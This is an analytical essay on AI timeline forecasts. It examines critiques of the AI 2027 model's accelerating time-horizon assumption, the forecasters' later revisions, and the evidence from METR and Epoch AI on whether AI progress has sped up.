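The simplest of titotal's objections is that the forecasters gave the 10% no range of uncertainty. Each simulation drew a different starting doubling time and a different threshold, but every superexponential run used exactly 10%. In *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Lifland how he had set the curve. Lifland said the original choice was crude, and that 0.9 had seemed "roughly reasonable".

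He added a range in May 2025, which moved the median date by only one month. But adding a range can widen the spread of dates without moving the median much. In the first table, cuts of 5% and 20% give waits of 51 and 22 months on Lifland's threshold. The original forecast therefore looked more certain than it should have, even if its median date was about right given the other assumptions.

A more surprising objection is that the date of the infinite horizon doesn't depend on how capable AI is today. The limit T₀/0.1 contains the first doubling time and the size of the cut, but not the starting horizon. The Reddit user mambo-12345 tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035, according to titotal.

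Fifteen nanoseconds is a 60-billionth of 15 minutes, so AI would need about 36 more doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, those would add more than 13 years. Under the 10% rule they add only eight months to Lifland's wait, which goes from 37 months to 45. (The median date moved much further in the test, probably because most runs used the other growth curves.)

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues against changing the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should have a much longer doubling time. The whole curve should therefore shift to the right, so that AI still doubles its horizon in 4.5 months once it reaches 15 minutes. On a curve shifted this way, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and AI would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

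That is a good answer to the nanosecond test, which combined a very weak AI with a doubling time measured on a much stronger one. But the forecast is still just as sensitive to the two numbers in T₀/0.1. The forecasters estimated T₀ from a handful of recent AI systems and chose 0.1 by judgement.

The simulation stops at a finite threshold, so the infinity isn't a serious problem for the forecast. titotal accepts that such a curve can be a useful approximation over a short period, but the forecasters still need evidence that it is a good one.

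### Two curves that fit the same past

Past data don't provide that evidence. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the AI 2027 curve without the research speed-up, and the other accelerates more gently. They fit the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives one of a few months.

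When titotal fitted the size of the cut to the data, it came out at 8.4% per doubling, with a first doubling time of about 4.6 months. Both are close to the values the forecasters had chosen, so 10% is a reasonable setting if the curve has the right shape. But the data can't establish whether the shape is right, and the shape determines whether the horizon is months long or infinite.

titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which data points to ignore. A plain exponential fitted to the whole record reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. A version of the AI 2027 curve with a 20% cut reaches both in the middle of 2026, and a curve that levels off at ten hours never reaches either. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited the group's own blog. Its members don't regard METR's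 data as strong evidence for acceleration, and they rely mainly on conceptual arguments.

### Why longer tasks might get easier to add

The forecasters' main conceptual argument, introduced in the first section, is that very long tasks rely on general skills such as planning. The AI Futures Project adds that these skills apply many times within a single project and are much the same across projects. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends more on specialized knowledge, which differs from task to task. An AI that learned to plan and correct its own mistakes could therefore improve at many long tasks at once.

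titotal doubts that this holds even for people, and doubts it more for language models. An amateur can often complete a one-week coding job by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year job usually takes someone with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The forecasters had recognized a related problem. They noted that AI had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning, so what is true of people might not carry over, and that progress could even slow down if every longer horizon needed a lot of new training on tasks of that length.

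Neither side has measured how hard these steps are for AI. Lifland later tried to check the 10% against his own intuitions, estimating how hard various steps were before working out what his estimates implied for the curve. His comparison of the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last. His comparison of one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30%. His estimates therefore suggest that the published curve speeds up too much on short tasks and too little on long ones.

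The two errors roughly cancel. If the cut is 7% up to a one-week horizon and 30% after that, the waits for the two thresholds are about 32 and 35 months, compared with 29 and 37 in the original. So the central dates may fairly summarize what Lifland believes, but this checks them against one person's intuition, not against evidence about AI.

### Why the horizon might become infinite

The second conceptual argument is that time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially if AI ever becomes better than people at coding tasks of every length. Such an AI could complete at least 80% of the tasks at any length, so its 80% time horizon would be infinite by definition. An exponential trend never reaches infinity. METR makes this argument in the paper that introduced its time-horizon measurements.

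The forecasters were less sure of this in April 2025. They put the argument in a footnote and warned that an AI's success rate might keep falling as tasks got longer, even if it was always higher than the human rate. By December 2025 the AI Futures Project considered the argument one of its two main ones. Its members now think that a superintelligent AI's success rate would probably either rise with task length or level off somewhere above 80%. They think the rate could still fall below 80% on extremely long tasks, but consider this less likely.

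They support this with a thought experiment about human programmers sped up 100 times. A sped-up programmer can make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary programmer needs for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, which is above the 80% mark. This works only if the attempts are independent and the programmer can tell when one has succeeded, which are strong conditions for a project that takes decades.

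titotal finds an infinite horizon implausible, because a person with unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. The AI Futures Project replies that, because a time horizon compares AI with people, an AI with an infinite horizon only has to do what people can do, within limits on time and computing power that grow with the length of the task.

Filan raised a more technical problem, which is that METR bases the length of a task only on people who completed it. If only one person in 10,000 can do a task but that person needs just an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. An AI that succeeded at 30% of such tasks would be far better at them than almost everyone, yet its 50% horizon would be under an hour. Lifland agreed that the definition can give odd results and said he would prefer one that assumes a person eventually finishes every task.

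The argument from infinity is fairly convincing about how the trend ends, but not about when. Horizons could double at a constant rate for decades and then shoot up shortly before AI overtakes people at every length. The forecasters think this is conceivable but that a gradual speed-up is more likely. When Filan suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and have horizons reach infinity in 2045, Lifland called this an unavoidable problem with current forecasts.

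Lifland described a possible early sign of the speed-up. An AI's success rate now falls steeply as tasks get longer. If AI is gaining general skills for long tasks, that slope should flatten before the horizon starts growing much faster. In the interview, he said this didn't seem to have happened yet. That is some evidence that acceleration hasn't begun, although he expects it to become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months.

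### Running the model backward

The forecasters measured progress in months at the 2024 rate, so their formula for the research speed-up can also describe earlier years. titotal ran it backward and found that it implied AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

The formula fails when p is negative. v is supposed to compare the speed of research with AI to its speed without AI, so it should be 1 when there are no useful AI tools. But when p is negative, the formula gives a v below 1, which falls toward zero as p decreases. titotal calculated that for v to be 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the formula would need a final value of only about 1.17, which would mean a superhuman coder barely speeds up research.

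Lifland had intended a different formula. He wanted to apply exponential growth to the gain over unassisted research, which is v − 1:

v = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^(p/P)

The intended formula never gives a value below 1, however far back it is extended. It also makes AI assistance arrive later. Halfway to the superhuman coder, algorithmic progress runs at 1.87 times its 2024 speed under the intended formula and 3.06 times under the published one. The waiting times in Lifland's forecast therefore shrink to 65% of their original length instead of 52%. The mistake had made his median date about nine months too early.

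The AI Futures Project reports that the model matches the past much better with the mistake fixed, both on research speed and on time horizons in the superexponential case. The exponential case matches past horizons worse than before. The group admits that the good match was partly luck. It also gives little weight to the oldest measurements, because METR used a different kind of task for them.

The test exposed an error that nobody could have seen by looking at the forecast for 2027. But it can't confirm the corrected formula, because almost any curve that stays near 1 until 2025 would match the past, whatever it did afterward.

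In their adjustment for faster research, the forecasters also ignored the diminishing returns described in the previous section. They assumed that researchers who worked twice as fast would improve software twice as fast. Lifland gave Filan the extreme example of an AI that speeds up research a millionfold, which would achieve an enormous amount today but very little if algorithms were already close to the limit of efficiency. Correcting the mistake in May 2025 moved the time-horizon model's median 13 months later, more than any other change in that update.

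### Judgement as part of the method

Someone who extends the trend by calendar date assumes that AI tools will never speed up research by much more than they already have. Lifland told Filan that this method also assumes no slowdown, even though past progress depended on investment and research staff growing at rates that companies can't sustain into the 2030s. He therefore relates time horizons to effective compute instead of the date, and forecasts how fast effective compute will grow. That lets him adjust for slowdowns as well as speed-ups.

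That is a good reason to model the inputs to AI progress separately, but each new part of the model needs its own numbers. titotal counted about nine parameters in the time-horizon model, with only 11 data points to test them, and argued that a complicated model can hide the answer its builders expected. titotal says people shouldn't base major decisions on a model that has neither strong theory nor a successful test behind it, and recommends plans that would work under a very wide range of futures.

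The AI Futures Project answers that people already make decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is weighing years of work against a later benefit, which requires a guess about the future even if they never put a number on it. The group thinks a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone, and compares its work to war games, which are useful without predicting a war exactly. It also published the model so that others could find its mistakes, and paid titotal $500 for finding some.

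This defence justifies forecasting with uncertain numbers, but it doesn't make them more certain. There was an argument for the direction of the 10% adjustment but almost nothing to support its size, so the size was a fudge factor in the original forecast. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. titotal complained partly that readers would have taken the graphs and simulations as a sign of more evidence than there was. One widely shared graph, captioned with the claim that each doubling gets 15% easier, showed a curve that didn't come from the model. Lifland agreed that it wasn't representative.

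The AI Futures Project also conceded that it should have looked more closely at the paths its simulations took, and that it had joined the parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps model badly. It withdrew one argument for acceleration, that companies had begun to release their systems sooner after training them. As titotal showed, shorter delays between training and release make progress look faster than it is. If anything, this would mean that some of the recent speed-up wasn't real.

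But the group kept the shrinking doubling time, and now thinks it should have given superexponential growth more than the original 45%. The corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones, together moved the time-horizon model's median on Lifland's estimates from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced this model, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because it assumes smaller research speed-ups along the way.

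## How the AI 2027 authors changed their adjustments

In December 2025, the group behind AI 2027 replaced its forecasting model with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and worked out why the new model gave later dates. With Lifland's median estimates, the old time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doubling times shrank and in September 2028 if they didn't. The new model predicts one in December 2031. Because doubling times shrink in the new model too, its date should be compared with January 2027, and the five-year difference comes from other changes.

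| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for other parameters, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Some of the two-year delay comes from allowing for diminishing returns, which the old model left out. The rest comes from lower estimates of how much AI helps on the way to a superhuman coder. About half of that reduction comes from fixing the formula error described in the previous section, and half from dropping an optimistic way of filling in the values between today's AI and the superhuman coder.

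Removing the shrinking doubling time from the old model would have delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by 20 months, slightly less than correcting the research speed-up did. The forecasters attribute only one delay, of about seven months, to slower measured progress, because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's estimates implied. Most of the change came from rethinking the model, so the original dates had depended heavily on modeling choices.

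### The shrinking doubling time in the new model

The new model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. This is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder because the AI doesn't have to be as fast or cheap.

The model still extends METR's time horizons to the length each forecaster thinks the milestone needs, but it uses the result only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. It then simulates how quickly a company reaches that amount. In the model, having a hundred times as many programmers working in parallel makes a team only about ten times as fast, and their work contributes less if the company lacks the chips to run experiments. The forecasters' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is twofold to about 200-fold.

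Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, checked how much the shrinking doubling time affects the forecast. With his own estimates, the automated coder arrives in 2029. If the doubling time of time horizons stays constant instead, it arrives in 2034. But if that constant doubling time is four months, roughly the pace since AI companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, it arrives in 2030. A faster constant rate can therefore bring the date forward nearly as much as a shrinking doubling time does.

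Kokotajlo doubted that the recent speed-up was evidence for a shrinking doubling time. Progress had sped up on other benchmarks too, including ones where nobody expected superexponential growth. He thought it more likely that the speed-up came from companies rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning. They couldn't keep doing that once reinforcement learning made up most of their training. If so, the growth rate should fall back toward its long-run average. He still preferred a superexponential curve, because he expects AI to reach an infinite horizon eventually.

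The threshold also remained very uncertain. Kokotajlo required an 80% time horizon of three years for an automated coder, while Lifland's estimate was around 130 years. A reader called both figures complete overkill, and Kokotajlo agreed that Lifland's was.

The group also weakened its adjustment for the period after AI takes over research. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The new model calculates this ratio from how quickly AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments, which the forecasters call research taste:

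ratio = 2^(B/m − 1)

B is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, as in the earlier research equation, and m is the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The formula leaves out growth in computing power and improvements in coding. With B at 0.315 and m at 0.248, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, so better taste alone doesn't produce an explosion. But doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the old model. The forecasters estimated m partly from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other tasks, and that speed may not be a good guide to research.

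### Judgement on top of the model

Both forecasters adjusted the model's dates. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet, and partly because he thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had also chosen a later date than the model's in April 2025, when its median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his was 2030. He now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth. The size of his delay is a fudge factor in the sense used here, but models of this kind tend to contain errors, and those found in the first model had mostly made its dates too early.

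For later milestones, Lifland adjusted in the other direction. His forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks was about 18 months earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the help AI could give in designing and manufacturing chips.

Kokotajlo added a year, moving his forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2030, partly out of caution. He felt intuitively that the milestone couldn't be more than five years away, given how much had happened in the previous five. He said he mostly trusted the model over that intuition, but he also had private information, which outsiders can't assess, that pointed toward earlier dates.

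Several newspapers reported the new model as a large retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. The forecasters objected in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that 2027 had been the single most likely year, not the median, and that they had never been confident in it. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI at the level of top experts moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035.

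Their medians had moved much further before they had a model. Kokotajlo's rough estimate was 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 in January 2024. Shifts this large make it harder to treat any later revision of two or three years as settling the question.

### The April and August updates

By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the arrival of the automated coder in mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, each about a year and a half earlier than before. Both had assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened this to four months and Lifland to 4.5, because METR had revised its measurements and newly tested systems had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon required for an automated coder from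 three years to one after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

Three years is about 1.6 doublings more than one year, so that cut saves just over six months at a constant four months per doubling. The faster doubling time shortens every remaining doubling by about a quarter. Kokotajlo had expected the trend to slow, so it was reasonable for him to change his mind after several more months of fast growth. But he also kept the assumption that doubling times would shrink, so the forecast again combined a fast recent rate with further acceleration.

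In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* introduced a forecast based on coding uplift. It assumes that the gain over unassisted work (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months each, they take 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028.

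The table shows what happens when one or two of these estimates change.

| Uplift now | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Months to automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 20 | 10 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the uplift, 1.04, comes from a METR experiment, while 4 is the average Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey. Depending on the choice between these two figures alone, the milestone falls anywhere from autumn 2027 to spring 2030.

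The required uplift matters much less. Doubling it from 20 to 40 adds only about five months. By contrast, Kokotajlo had been unsure whether the required time horizon was one month or 100 years. That range spans about ten doublings, which would take 41 months at four months each. This is one reason AI Futures Project gives uplift more weight than time horizons.

The other reason is that assumptions about acceleration matter less. If each doubling of the gain took 10% less time than the last, the 21 months would fall to 18. The same rule halved the wait for Lifland's original ten-year horizon. The full model includes some acceleration in uplift, because it assumes that AI eventually takes over even the hardest coding tasks, but most of that acceleration comes near the end.

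The new method doesn't need a large acceleration adjustment, but its uncertainty now lies in two numbers that are hard to measure. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the AI in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers who had the impression that growth was slower.

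The forecasters argue that exaggeration by staff doesn't affect the doubling time unless it has been growing. That is right if people exaggerate the gain by the same proportion each time. But the surveys also differed in other ways, since the 1.25 was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 was a geometric mean. Small errors in the earlier figure also change the result a lot. If uplift was 1.5 at the start, the gain rose only sixfold and took about 2.7 months to double.

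A reader raised a more basic objection, that a large speed-up for human programmers doesn't show that AI could work without them. If people still had to do one essential step, they could become 20 times as fast and the company would still need them. The full model addresses this by assuming a distribution of difficulty for coding tasks, but the simple calculation assumes that a 20-fold speed-up is enough for AI to replace them.

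The August update also extrapolated revenue. A leading AI company's yearly revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each forecaster guessed how much revenue would correspond to an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the inputs himself and all three methods use the same projections of computing power. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, except that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his.

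### Grading reality against AI 2027

AI 2027 made enough specific predictions for its authors to compare them with events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse measure. By August they put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included.

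To turn a pace into a date, they stretch the time between the scenario's publication and its milestone:

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/pace

The automated coder arrives in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, in early 2028 at 60%, and in about March 2027 at 90%. Kokotajlo moved his August forecast one month earlier to account for this method.

This calculation contains a large hidden adjustment for acceleration, because it assumes that events will follow the scenario's curve to the end, only more slowly, and AI 2027 has progress speeding up enormously during 2027. A good match in 2025 and early 2026 can't test whether that speedup will happen. Moreover, the gain from AI in software research, which drives the later acceleration, was much further behind the scenario in August than the other measures were. AI Futures Project said this was partly because it had overestimated the gain at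 the start of the scenario.

Some predictions failed outright. The scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but the forecasters found no sign of this, and the leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security. The largest numerical error was in predicting the result of a survey on how much attention the public paid to AI. Public attention has little to do with how fast the technology improves, so a reader suggested leaving the survey out, which would have raised the estimated pace.

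### The return to 2027

In November the forecasters moved their dates much further in response to METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

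The forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This means an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median forecast for its arrival had been about 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

They reached these dates in several ways:

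| Method | Adds further acceleration? | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | No | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | No | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | Yes | July or December 2027 |
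| Keep only model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Yes | February 2027 |

The forecast dates no longer depend much on further acceleration, since continuing at the recent rate already leads to late 2027 or 2028. They depend much more on whether the estimate of the recent rate is right and whether that rate will last. The February date is the least secure because it uses only the small fraction of simulations that fitted a surprising measurement. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because the speed-up had to grow more slowly than in most of the simulations they had kept. They looked for the reason their August model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

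All the forecasts since August assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the published documentation implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Forecasts made before and after August are therefore not strictly comparable. If governments or companies slow development down, a late arrival won't show that a forecast made since August was wrong.

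Other commentators thought the November revision went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and give no new reason to think a superhuman AI researcher would quickly surpass experts in other fields, where it might need data that is slow to collect. He also thought more computing power for experiments probably caused some of Anthropic's speed-up. If so, AI accounts for less than a 1.7-fold speed-up, and the feedback loop is weaker than the forecasters assume.

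Whether AI is ahead of AI 2027 also depends on the measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario with the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. By that measure, AI was far behind the scenario, and the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026.

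## Whether measured AI progress has accelerated

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before combines two claims that need separate evidence: that AI has been improving faster, and that AI caused much of the increase. Progress can speed up because people invent a better training method with no help from AI. AI can also do a growing share of the research without a visible speed-up, if the remaining problems get harder as fast as the tools get better.

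AI progress clearly sped up in 2024 on programming and mathematics tests. It is less clear whether progress has kept speeding up since then, and the evidence that AI is responsible for the speedup comes almost entirely from one company.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR tests AI systems on about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most of the tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

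p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t, h is its 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, but its success rate can vary widely among tasks that take people about the same time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original task set. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

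### Doubling times since 2019

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI systems. The table shows how this changed the trend.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
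| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

(METR didn't retest the systems from before 2023, so the first row still uses the old estimates for them.)

The doubling time gets shorter in each row, but the three periods overlap, so a single speedup could produce this pattern without continuous acceleration. For example, if the horizon doubled every 200 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days for the next two years, the average doubling time would be 148 days measured from 2019, 109 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

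Part of the apparent acceleration came from METR's new tasks. They lowered its time-horizon estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and raised its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, from 289 to 320 minutes. The average doubling time between the two systems therefore fell from about 147 days to 116, even though the systems had not changed. METR thinks the new set is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

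Data up to April 2026 changed the trend very little. Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. So there is no sign that the doubling time kept shrinking in early 2026, although a few extra months of data would be unlikely to show it.

### How reliable the horizons are

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had made all its fitted curves slightly too shallow. This had raised the 50% horizons of strong systems and tended to lower those of weak ones, so it exaggerated growth. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the rate since 2024.

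The choice of tasks matters more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the whole set but 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks METR had made public. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the difference arose because a handful of tasks can change the result a lot. Most of the gap came from a few AI research problems that suit Opus 4.6 particularly well.

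The formula can also give a model a shorter time horizon when it does better on easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and lowered the estimated success rate on hard tasks.

The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. METR measured them for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Correcting for this noise might cut the horizons of the best systems by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a 60% cut or no cut.

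None of these problems is large enough to explain away the speed-up since 2024. A 60% cut removes only 1.3 doublings, while two years at 88.6 days per doubling give 8.2, compared with 3.7 at the long-run rate. The measurements are much less useful over shorter periods, because the error range for a single system is often a factor of two in each direction. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose ranges overlap substantially even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better.

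The task set also has few problems left that are difficult for the newest models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours. METR's chart therefore provides little evidence about the period when any help from AI should have been greatest.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and cyber tests

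The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this problem because harder tests can replace those that AI has mastered. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a speed-up of roughly 90%. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons gave a smaller speed-up of 40%, beginning in October 2024.

Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. But the method that produced these dates looks for a single breakpoint, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the real acceleration might be more gradual. The 2024 break is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but not that it did so suddenly.

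After the break, the index rose at a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year until September 2026. In November, the top score reached 174, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress. GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, has a score fixed at 150, so at 15 points a year the top score in November should have been about 169. The extra five points equal four months of progress at that rate. They could be the start of a faster trend, but the uncertainty range for a single system can be wider than five points. Epoch's range for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, runs from 151.5 to 158.4.

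A steady rise on the index also doesn't prove that AI ability is growing steadily. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A different statistical model could show acceleration in the same data.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. It also reported that the newest systems were ahead of the earlier trend on its own cyber tasks. That makes cybersecurity the best candidate for acceleration beyond the 2024 step. But cyber tasks usually have a clear test of success, such as gaining access to a computer, which makes them unusually easy to train AI on, so progress on them may be a poor guide to progress on work that is harder to score.

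### Three explanations for the faster trend

Forecasters can interpret the speed-up since 2024 as continuous acceleration, a single step to a faster steady rate, or a temporary boost after which the doubling time returns to roughly what it was.

The acceleration would be temporary if it came from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, the explanation Kokotajlo once favoured. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold while adding only 9% to the total. A second tenfold increase adds 83%, and a third multiplies the total by 5.5. After the early increases, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company can add computing power.

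Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity. The researchers fitted each curve to early data and checked how well it predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. They did this for four measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

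Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other systems, best predicted the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This favours a single step change over continuous acceleration. But several accelerating curves predicted each measure nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives an AI system only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers hadn't concentrated on in reinforcement learning. The result fits the idea that the speed-up came from training on particular kinds of work, although Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress may not have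 accelerated as much in writing, management or laboratory science.

The steady rise of the Epoch index is the strongest evidence that progress sped up in a single step. Over two years, strong continuous acceleration would have noticeably raised the yearly gain, but the gain stayed steady and did not fall back to eight points. The increase could still prove temporary, though, and any continuing acceleration could be too slow to notice.

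Future time horizon measurements could distinguish between the three explanations, but it would take time. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon and a current doubling time of 120 days. The continuous acceleration scenario follows AI 2027's 10% rule. The temporary boost scenario assumes that the boost ends immediately and the doubling time returns to 196 days.

| Explanation | Horizon after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
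|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous acceleration | 47 hours | 174 hours | 7,600 hours |
| Single step | 46 hours | 132 hours | 1,100 hours |
| Temporary boost | 31 hours | 58 hours | 210 hours |

After a year, the curves for continuous acceleration and a single step differ by only about 30%, far less than the usual error in one of METR's measurements. After two years they differ sevenfold, and a forecaster who chose the wrong one would already have been badly wrong for some time.

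Every horizon in the table is also beyond the limit of METR's current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to create, and paying people to spend weeks on them is even harder. Other tests have a similar limit, since AI systems tend to reach the maximum score within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. As they get close to it, measured progress slows even if AI is improving faster than before. Researchers then have to link the old test's scores to those of a new one, and how they do this can create apparent acceleration or hide real acceleration.

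### A second speed-up at Anthropic

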